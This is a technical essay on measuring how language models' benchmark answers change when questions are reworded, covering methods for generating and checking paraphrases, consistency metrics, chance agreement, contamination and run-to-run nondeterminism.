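In a doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) defines paraphrases as pieces of language that have the same meaning but can use different words and structures. Wahle counts "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as paraphrases, although they share no words. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" keeps almost every word but reverses the meaning. The number of shared words therefore shows how much the wording changed, but not whether the meaning stayed the same.

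A tester first decides which kinds of change to make. BenchDrift, a system from IBM that Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Wording Effect*, sorts them into four groups:

- Linguistic changes affect vocabulary, syntax and style, such as a switch from active to passive.
- Referential changes affect names, units and values, such as "half an hour" for "30 minutes".
- Pragmatic changes affect tone and context, such as setting a sum in an artist's studio.
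- Structural changes affect the order and organisation of the information.

When a tester simply asks a model to paraphrase each question, nobody knows which kinds of change the test covers. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with five controlled kinds of change. Averaged over the five, rewording lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, by only 0.12% relative to the original. But formal style raised it by 1.92%, and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

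### Writing and filtering the candidates

Faghih and colleagues, whose 13-model study found large changes in individual answers behind steady accuracies, used this procedure:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question, following either a randomly chosen tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a requested tone, such as polite or casual.
2. Software counts the words that the two versions share and divides by the length of the shorter one. It discards the rewording if the result is 0.8 or more, because the change is too slight.
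3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two versions ask for the same thing.
4. A separate, smaller model checks that each version logically implies the other.

The last check has to test whether each wording implies the other. "My chihuahua is sick" implies "My dog is sick", but not the reverse, so a one-way check could accept a rewording that loses information.

Mathematics questions allow a simpler check. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) had a model reword problems while keeping every number, formula and constraint. Software then compared the numbers in the two versions and requested a new rewording if they differed. This catches a common error, but it would miss a change from "5 mm less" to "5 mm more" and wrongly reject "half an hour" for "30 minutes".

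In BenchDrift, a language model called the validator checks whether a reader who had never seen the original question would reach the same answer from the rewording alone. It should accept "half an hour" for 30 minutes but reject "72 hours" for 8 days. This check works only for questions with a recorded answer, so opinion questions need another method.

### One good rewording and one doubtful one

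In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, a store sells apples for $3 and oranges for $5. John buys 4 apples and 2 oranges, and the question is how much he spends. In the rewording, the question is the total cost of "4 apples at $3 apiece and 2 oranges at $5 apiece". This leaves out John and the store, which don't affect the answer of $22.

Another example describes four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick, the second is 50 mm, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first. The answer is their total thickness, 188 mm. BenchDrift reworded the problem by "interrogative expansion", which breaks a problem into a series of questions. The new version begins with "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?", followed by questions about the thickness of the third book and, finally, the total.

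The original question stated the 5 mm difference as a fact, but the reworded version asks for it. Microsoft's Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which was marked wrong. Thakur and colleagues print only part of the rewording, so the measurements may be in the part they left out. If the full version doesn't include them, Phi-4 was right. Even if it does, the rewording asks the model several questions instead of one.

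### Checking a sample by hand

Automatic checks make mistakes, so someone needs to read a sample of the rewordings that pass. Faghih and colleagues had five people do this for about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA.

Each GSM8K question had about eight rewordings, so if every disagreement was a faulty rewording and the faults fell at random, an error rate of 7.6% would leave 47% of the questions with at least one faulty rewording. This would have little effect on a majority vote over the wordings, but it could greatly reduce worst-case accuracy, because one faulty rewording is enough to make the model fail the question.

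On GSM8K, all 13 models, both strong and weak, had average accuracy 3 to 6 points lower across the wordings than on the original questions. The accuracy of each model's most common answer across wordings was usually within 2 points of its accuracy on the originals. A few faulty rewordings per question would produce this pattern, but so would genuine mistakes on a few wordings.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only the rewordings that GPT-5 also approved. For Llama-3 8B, the share of questions where the result on the original wording differed from the majority result barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. It fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. These last two drops amount to only 11 to 13 questions each, but they suggest that faulty rewordings can account for a large part of a strong model's apparent inconsistency.

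The quality of rewordings also depends on the model that writes them. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, researchers inspected 50 rewordings from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of them, Qwen3 4B in 78%, and Gemma 3 27B in 62%. Nearly all the rewordings were fluent, so checking only for awkward English would have missed most of the changes in meaning.

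A tester can improve the rewording instructions by checking a sample of the rewritten questions. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), researchers read 200 questions that GPT-4o had rewritten and revised the prompt until they found no changes of meaning. Errors could remain outside the sample. If 1.5% of all the rewritten questions were faulty, a random sample of 200 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time.

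Some kinds of rewording are much harder to check than others. Chataigner and colleagues had people judge whether 4,452 rewordings followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. They then measured how often people agreed when their automatic filter accepted a rewording.

| Kind of change | Example | Accepted by the filter and also by people |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | "I got your email" becomes "I have received your email" | 93% |
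| Prepositions | "Results of the competition" becomes "Results for the competition" | 89% |
| African American English | "They are walking too fast" becomes "They walking too fast" | 83% |
| Synonyms | "Google bought YouTube" becomes "Google acquired YouTube" | 67% |
| Active to passive or the reverse | "Pat loves Chris" becomes "Chris is loved by Pat" | 43% |

Many of the rejected rewordings kept the meaning but sounded unnatural or changed more than they should have. Even so, these figures cast doubt on the study's most striking results, which came from the two kinds of change with the most faulty rewordings. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% when sentences changed between active and passive voice, and its accuracy on econometrics rose by 5.6% when synonyms replaced some words.

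Human judgements can also be unreliable. Two annotators' agreement was only about 0.2 on synonyms, compared with more than 0.75 on prepositions and formal style, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the annotators was an expert in African American English, so their judgements of those sentences are also less reliable.

### Thirty-four models and a quarter of a million rewordings

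Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to reword nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Each question was reworded five times, with the answer options and their order unchanged. The researchers then gave 34 models the original questions and all the rewordings. On average, a model's answer varied across the six wordings for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

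To see how rewording affected the scores, they created 1,000 versions of each benchmark, choosing one of the six wordings of each question at random. They then compared each model's original score with the middle half of its 1,000 new scores. On MMLU, the original score was above this range for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. If the original wordings were no easier than the rest, only about a quarter of the models would be above the range. The pattern was similar on the other five benchmarks, so rewording usually lowered accuracy.

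Lunardi and colleagues found that model rankings mostly held when questions were reworded. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. At 0.9, about one pair of models in 20 changes order. But average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, a range wide enough for most models to stay in order easily. The top four averaged 84–87%, so their order could still depend on the wording.

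No one checked these rewordings by hand, and Lunardi and colleagues leave that check to future work. They offer two indirect signs of quality. First, models gave more distinct answers as more rewordings were added. But that number can never fall when a wording is added, and faulty rewordings would raise it faster than good ones. Second, average accuracy was 54% on both the first and fifth rewordings, which shows that the two sets were equally hard, but not that either kept the original meaning.

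GPT-4o mini was also instructed to complete any sentence fragment in a natural way. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, each question is an unfinished passage and the model being tested has to choose the right continuation, so a rewording that completes the passage may interfere with the task.

### BenchDrift's range of scores

Thakur and colleagues used BenchDrift to test eight openly available models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard. Software first checked each question for features such as names or quotation marks to determine which of 32 kinds of change could apply to it. Mistral-Large then wrote the rewordings, GPT-OSS-120B validated them and Llama-3.3-70B judged the answers. The tested models reasoned step by step and always chose the most probable next word.

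For each model and benchmark, they report accuracy on the original wording and two further scores:

best case = original accuracy + share of questions that went from wrong to right under at least one rewording

worst case = original accuracy − share of questions that went from right to wrong under at least one rewording

Phi-4 got 93.4% of the GSM8K questions right in their original wording. It got 38.2% right under every wording and 99.2% under at least one. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, models got an average of 74.7% of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others.

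The effect varied greatly by type of change. Interrogative expansion turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while added whitespace did so for 11.7%. Any effect from whitespace is surprising, since it changes none of the words. Some of that 11.7% may be run-to-run variation or errors by the judge. Repeating the original wording would have shown how often correct answers are marked wrong on a second run without any change to the question.

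Two of the main conclusions Thakur and colleagues draw from these results are that sensitivity to phrasing doesn't fade as models improve, and that fragility is a property of the rewording rather than the model. Both conclusions need qualifying.

### How much of the gap comes from the number of wordings?

Worst-case accuracy can only fall as a tester adds wordings. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering any wording of any question correctly, and its errors are independent. It would get 77% of questions right under all of 5 wordings, 60% under all of 10, and only 36% under all of 20:

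0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly under any wording, and its errors are independent. It would answer all 20 wordings of a question correctly about 36% of the time, slightly below Phi-4's worst-case accuracy. This calculation is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent. A model may fail a hard question under many wordings and an easy one under none, so its worst-case accuracy falls more slowly as wordings are added.

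Thakur and colleagues report an average of 20.2 rewordings per question in BenchDrift, ranging from 3 to 92, but refer to roughly 13 in a later analysis, so the number is uncertain. In that analysis, 67.2% of questions changed result under at least one rewording. Testing eight random rewordings per question identified 88% of those questions. Testing one identified 30% of them, which means that a single random rewording changed the result on about 20% of all questions. That figure is more useful than the 74.7-point gap for someone who wants to know what happens when a user phrases a question differently.

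Thakur and colleagues treat a correct answer to any rewording of a question as a sign of hidden ability. But most MMLU questions have four options, and a model that guessed independently on 20 wordings of each would be right at least once on 99.7% of these questions. Best-case scores of 90–97% on MMLU, which count a question as correct if the model answers any wording correctly, are therefore weak evidence of knowledge. A single success is better evidence of ability on mathematics questions, where a lucky guess is less likely.

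### Do stronger models depend more on wording?

In BenchDrift, strong models lost far more correct answers than they gained, while weak models often gained more than they lost. But a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points and has 93.4 to lose. Suppose rewording changes the result on the same share *d* of a model's right answers and of its wrong ones. If its original accuracy is *A*, then

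loss − gain = *dA* − *d*(1 − *A*) = *d*(2*A* − 1)

The difference rises linearly with accuracy, even though every model is equally sensitive to wording. If *d* is 50%, a model that starts at 95% accuracy loses 47.5 points and gains 2.5, while one that starts at 50% loses 25 and gains 25. Thakur and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship in their data (a correlation of 0.98), and much of it probably comes from this arithmetic.

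A fairer way to compare the models is by the share of questions that each one answered correctly in the original wording but got wrong under at least one rewording. The last column of the table gives this share for GSM8K, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right under every wording | Right under the original | Right under at least one | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% |
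| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2% | 86.2% | 98.2% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4% | 48.0% | 88.6% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 48.0% | 88.8% | 91% |

By this measure, the stronger models were more consistent. The trend was much weaker on MMLU, where all eight models lost between 71% and 88%. Neither benchmark supports the claim that the best models depend most on wording.

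Qwen3-8B's score in BenchDrift is also suspiciously low. Faghih and colleagues measured 93.2% for the same model on GSM8K, while the two studies' scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by no more than 4 points. Something in BenchDrift's setup, such as a limit on reply length, probably kept Qwen3-8B from answering many questions correctly. If so, some of its apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the setup.

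### Did the rewordings keep the task the same?

Some of BenchDrift's changes arguably alter the task, including interrogative expansion, removing content and adding ambiguity. Each rewording had to pass the validator, but no person checked the validator or the judge. Thakur and colleagues call this the most important open question about their exact numbers. By the same arithmetic as earlier, if 5% of the accepted rewordings were faulty and each question had 20, about 64% of questions would have at least one faulty rewording.

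Thakur and colleagues also tried other language models in the three roles. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed, but the average loss fell from 45.9 points to between 34.0 and 36.2, and the gap between best and worst cases fell from about 75 points to between 60 and 62. They say these differences are within the confidence intervals for single results. Those intervals are at most 4.4 points either way, and the average loss fell by much more than that, so the choice of models for the three roles clearly affects the size of the result.

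The tested models also largely agreed on which kinds of change were most harmful, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. This agreement is the evidence that fragility depends on the kind of rewording rather than on the model. But if interrogative expansion often removes facts needed to answer the question, every model will fail on it, and the agreement would result from faulty rewordings.

On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues found mixed results across wordings on 22% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. In BenchDrift, the figures were 71% and 79%. Faghih and colleagues used only about eight rewordings per question, but in BenchDrift's analysis, eight were enough to reveal most of the changes. The rest of the difference probably comes from BenchDrift's more drastic changes, its weaker checks or its marking. BenchDrift's results show that drastic changes to a question's form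 cause many failures, but they are a poor estimate of how often a model fails on an ordinary rewording.

### Memorised wordings

Even when all the rewordings are sound, a fall in accuracy can have several causes. One is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. A model that memorised the original wordings would do better on them than on new ones. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models scored lower on reworded ARC questions, and took this as a sign of memorisation, brittleness, or both.

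Lunardi and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing benchmarks of different ages, since older ones have had more time to get into training data. Rewording the questions lowered the scores of more models on older benchmarks than on newer ones, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant.

Faghih and colleagues note that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a rewording. A familiar phrasing can also help a model that has never seen the question. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options as well, and examined questions where a small model's answer changed. In English, some correct options had been easier to pick because they were short, common terms such as "mutualism", and scores fell slightly after rewording. In Spanish, the translated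 options were already wordier, so rewording helped about as often as it hurt.

Training data can also contain reworded versions of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for these semantic duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They searched all the data from later training stages but only 1% of the much larger pretraining data. Even so, they found duplicates of every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs, because these filters mostly look for matching text.

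They then trained Olmo 3 on either exact or reworded copies of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on the original wordings of both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves with either kind of copy. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy on the copied half from 37% to 48%, but reworded copies raised it only to 39%. The benefit therefore depended on the wording in ZebraLogic but not in MuSR, though the ZebraLogic result is harder to interpret because about half of its puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data.

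If a model's accuracy falls after rewording, it may have memorised the original wordings, but steady accuracy doesn't rule out contamination. A model trained on many versions of the MuSR questions could keep its high score under every rewording without doing any better on other reasoning tests.

### Rewordings that make a question easier

A language model that rewords a question may also make it easier, by replacing an unusual phrase with a common one or putting the facts in a clearer order. Testing with these rewordings could then miss a weakness that real users' phrasings would expose.

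In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), having a model rewrite the questions raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points across the models and benchmarks tested. But the model rewrote them using added background information that didn't contain the answer, so the gain doesn't show what rewording alone would do.

One of BenchDrift's changes turns a word problem into a short program. For a problem about apples and oranges, the program states the formula for the total cost, so the model only has to do the arithmetic. The original also required it to work out what to calculate. Across all the questions rewritten as programs, this change corrected 21.6% of wrong answers, more than any other kind of change. It also made 41.2% of correct answers wrong, perhaps because some models handle the unfamiliar format badly.

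Rewordings from real users would avoid the tidying, but someone would still have to check that each one asks for the same answer.

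## Computing consistency and allowing for chance

Once a tester has marked a model's answers to several sound wordings of each item, the results form a table with a row for each item and a column for each wording. Different summaries of that table can give very different impressions of the same model. Some of the differences within a row would also have appeared if the tester had repeated the same wording every time.

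### Five items under four wordings

In this example, 1 means right and 0 means wrong.

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The model scores 60% under every wording, so the spread in accuracy between the best and worst wordings is zero. But it gets only items 1 and 2 right under every wording, so its worst-case accuracy is 40%. It gets four items right under at least one wording, so its best-case accuracy is 80%. The difference between worst-case and best-case accuracy always equals the share of items that flip, which here is 40% (items 3 and 4).

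Pairwise agreement compares two wordings at a time. Wordings 1 and 3 give the same result on every item, and so do wordings 2 and 4. The other four pairs disagree on items 3 and 4. On average, two wordings agree on 73% of items. For an item that the model gets right under *c* of *n* wordings, the share of pairs that agree is

1 − 2*c*(*n* − *c*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

which is 1/3 for items 3 and 4 and 1 for the others. A tester who had tried only wordings 1 and 3 would have found no inconsistency at all.

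| Measure | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in accuracy | 0 points | How much does the total score depend on the wording? |
| Worst-case accuracy | 40% | How often is the model right under all these wordings? |
| Best-case accuracy | 80% | How often does at least one wording get a right answer? |
| Share of items that flip | 40% | How many items depend on the wording chosen? |
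| Pairwise agreement | 73% | How often do two wordings give the same result? |

The spread is the right figure for judging whether a new wording would change a leaderboard. Worst-case accuracy suits uses where a single failure could do serious harm. Best-case accuracy is useful if someone can check each answer and try again, though lucky guesses inflate it.

Worst-case accuracy, best-case accuracy and the share of items that flip all depend on the number of wordings, as the BenchDrift results showed. Pairwise agreement becomes more precise with more wordings of the same kind but doesn't rise or fall on average, so it is the best of these measures for comparing studies.

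### The same result or the same answer

The table doesn't show changes from one wrong answer to another. If the correct option for item 5 is A and the model chose B, C, B and D, all four results are incorrect, so they agree in all six pairs of wordings, but the answers agree in only one. Agreement between answers matters more to a user who will act on whatever answer the model gives.

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, measured agreement between answers with a consistency rate. They take all the answers a model gave to one item, find the share of pairs that match, and average this share over the items:

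consistency rate = average over items of (matching pairs / all pairs)

Ten answers make 45 pairs. The formula printed in the paper counts every pair twice in the numerator but once in the denominator, so implementations need to correct it. Two multiple-choice answers match if they give the same letter. For mathematics, software checks whether two expressions are equivalent, so 1/2 and 0.5 match.

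*SCORE* reports this rate alongside the average, lowest and highest accuracy. It covers ten templates, changes in option order, and five runs of one template with the model's words sampled at random. The templates change the instructions and where they appear, but not the wording of the question. Llama-3.1 70B, for example, named William McKinley as the person on the $500 bill under one template and Benjamin Franklin under another.

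Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats its wrong answers is arguably preferable. Developers can find and correct repeated errors more easily, but these errors can also falsely reassure a user, as when a model repeats the same wrong diagnosis.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

A model that guesses at random gives the same answer twice about 50% of the time with two options, 25% with four and 10% with ten. Nalbandyan and colleagues mention the number of options as one possible reason consistency was higher on AGIEval, a set of exam questions with up to five options, than on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten.

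Accurate models also agree with themselves by chance. If a model scores 95% under each of two wordings and its errors fall on unrelated items, the results will still agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²). A common correction is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the five-item example, chance agreement is 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) and kappa is 0.44. A model that scores 95% under both wordings and agrees on 93% of items has a kappa of only 0.26, because its high agreement comes mostly from its high accuracy. Kappa is imprecise with so few errors unless the test has many items.

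This correction doesn't show whether the wording caused the remaining disagreement. To find that out, the tester needs to know how often the model's answers differ when the same prompt is repeated.

### RoParQ's logarithmic score

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, proposed a measure called XParaCon that uses the spread in accuracy within each item. Each question has three wordings: the original, one rewording by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answers each wording with the options in eight different orders, so each wording has an accuracy between 0 and 1. The score is

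XParaCon = −log₂(average over items of the standard deviation of the three accuracies)

For example, a model might get an item right in all eight orders under two wordings and in four of the eight under the third. The accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.5, and their standard deviation is about 0.24. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, so higher scores are better and each extra point means the average standard deviation is half as large. A perfectly consistent model has no finite score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

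The table shows results on the mathematics questions, with the scores converted back to standard deviations.

| Model | Accuracy | XParaCon | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.4% | 2.73 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 1.92 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.3% | 3.11 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.9% | 5.16 | 0.03 |

Mistral-7B appears more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B partly because it is often wrong. An item that a model fails under every wording has a standard deviation of zero, just like one it always gets right.

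The choice of items also puts Llama-3.1-8B at a disadvantage, because Choi used that model to select them. An item was kept only if the model was right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings, and about a third of the candidates qualified. Llama-3.1-8B was therefore bound to look inconsistent on these items, while other models might struggle with different ones. The scores also can't be used to estimate how often any of these models would be inconsistent on ordinary questions.

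Chance can produce much of the remaining spread. If a model had an 86% chance of being right on every prompt, whatever the wording, and its errors were independent, its XParaCon would be about 3.2 or 3.5, depending on the formula for the standard deviation. Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.1. Real errors cluster on hard items, which would make the chance spread smaller, but we can't tell from XParaCon alone how much of the spread comes from wording.

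Choi also trained three small models to restate each question and check that the answer stayed the same. On general knowledge, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's XParaCon score from 2.19 to 2.63. On mathematics, it raised the score from 1.92 to 2.32 but lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 68.5%, a loss that the XParaCon score alone would not show.

### Different answers to identical questions

The temperature *T* controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The model gives each possible next token a score, and if token *i* has the score *y*ᵢ, its probability is

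*p*ᵢ = e^(*y*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*y*ⱼ/*T*)

If two tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%. A temperature of zero therefore means always taking the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

In *SCORE*, Llama-3.1 405B scored between 72.6% and 72.9% on MMLU-Pro in five runs of the same template at a temperature of 0.7, but two runs gave the same answer only 83.3% of the time. Across all the models, 85% of the answers to the easiest MATH problems were identical in every run, compared with 29.6% for the hardest.

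Greedy decoding should remove this variation, but computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Many models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which can only represent numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

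Running a model involves enormous numbers of additions, and their order, which affects rounding, can depend on the type and number of processors and on how many requests they handle together. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes after that may then differ. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

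Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, in BF16 and in the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

| Measure across the 12 set-ups | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 0 |
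| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| MATH500 items where the text differed | over 90% | 2.2% |

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is slightly less than three problems. The MATH500 score was much steadier, even though the text of nearly every reply changed at some point. These figures don't show how many MATH500 items flipped.

FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues also propose a compromise, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and the output text differed on fewer than 3.4% of items.

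People who use a model through a company's servers can't choose the number format or the batch size. The company groups their requests with other people's, and the groups change constantly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified these changes as a primary reason hosted models give varying answers at a temperature of zero.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, asked five models the same questions ten times at a temperature of zero. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o's median accuracy was 69%. It got 88% right in at least one run but only 44% right in all ten, so it answered 44 questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, with no change of wording. The other 56 were always right or always wrong, but the model gave the same answer every time on only 50 of them, so it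 must have switched between wrong answers on the remaining six.

GPT-4o is an old model, and most newer results are steadier. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times at a temperature of zero on 150 tasks that require calling software tools. For each model, the result changed between runs on one to four tasks (0.7% to 2.7%). These tasks need only a short, structured reply, so an early difference has less room to grow. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, reports that the variation left at a temperature of zero is limited to the few items where two options are nearly tied. It also notes that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, so testers may have to sample.

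### Did the wording cause the flip?

Item 3 in the example has the results 1, 0, 1, 0. The model may fail reliably under wordings 2 and 4, or it may have a 50% chance of success under any wording. In the second case, it would give mixed results in four attempts 87.5% of the time. Asking each wording once can't distinguish these explanations. If the tester asks each wording several more times, a wording effect will repeat, while a chance pattern usually won't.

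A tester should therefore compare any disagreement between wordings with the noise floor from repeated answers to the same wording, using the same measure for both. In their tool-calling study, Chen and colleagues changed the prompts in four ways, such as removing extra spaces or adding an instruction to use the tools. They report that these changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeated runs, but this ratio divides the spread of results on single tasks by the spread of the total score, which varies much less. The paper's standard deviations and correlations can instead be used to compare how many tasks changed result when the prompt was changed and when it was only repeated.

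| Model | Two runs of the same prompt | Two different prompts (median pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the prompt typically caused no more flips than rerunning the same prompt. For the other two models, the effect seems real but small. With 150 tasks, 1% is only one or two tasks.

*SCORE* allows a rougher comparison, because it reports the consistency rate both across templates and across repeated runs.

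| Model | MMLU-Pro, ten templates | MMLU-Pro, five runs | MATH, ten templates | MATH, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79.8% | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 72.0% | 74.8% | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 70.8% | 79.8% | 50.1% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.1% | 92.5% | 58.3% | 68.3% |

Llama-3.1 70B had a consistency rate of 72% when the template changed, but its answers agreed only slightly more often when the template stayed the same, so the template explains little of the inconsistency. Qwen2 7B, by contrast, gave very stable answers until the template changed.

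We can't simply subtract one rate from the other. The repeated runs used a temperature of 0.7, while the template test apparently used greedy decoding, which is less random. The MMLU-Pro rates across templates also seem to include one template with an instruction to reply with only a single letter. That template, which is in 9 of the 45 pairs, sharply lowered every model's accuracy, probably because it discouraged written reasoning.

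### Meaningless text before the question

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, July 2026) measured its noise floor much more carefully. It tested whether irrelevant text changes a model's answers. The researchers made ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each from words invented out of random letters. They put these contexts before questions from MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions).

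Eight models answered each question 20 times without any context and twice with each of the ten contexts. This gave 20 answers in each condition, all at a temperature of 1. The change for question *i* is

Δᵢ = accuracy with context − accuracy without context

Zhang and colleagues summarise these changes with two measures:

- Instability is the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions. A question that goes from 50% to 70% and one that goes from 70% to 50% both count as 20 points.
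- Worst-tail degradation is the average drop in accuracy over the tenth of questions with the largest drops.

Both measures would be above zero even if the contexts had no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 points on average. In a benchmark made up entirely of such questions, the worst tenth would show a drop of about 28 points by chance.

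To estimate this noise floor, Zhang and colleagues used only the 20 answers given without context. For each question, they randomly drew one set of these answers to stand for the baseline and ten more sets for the contexts. They calculated both measures from these sets, repeated the process 1,000 times, and subtracted the averages from the observed figures. The table shows the results for six of the models on GPQA Diamond, in percentage points. The adjusted figures may differ from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.

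| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability: observed | Noise floor | Adjusted | Worst tail: observed | Noise floor | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 28.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | −0.8 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 26.1 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 26.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 |
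| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 34.0 | 12.4 | 21.5 |

Without a correction for the noise floor, gpt-oss-120b would seem to lose 26.6 points on its worst questions, but about two-thirds of that loss is due to chance. Mistral-Large-3's loss is mostly not due to chance. Its accuracy fell by only 3 points overall, but on its worst-affected tenth (19 questions) it fell by 53.2 points even after the correction.

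On all four benchmarks, gpt-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, but its adjusted instability reached 4.9. Accuracy changed more for some other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

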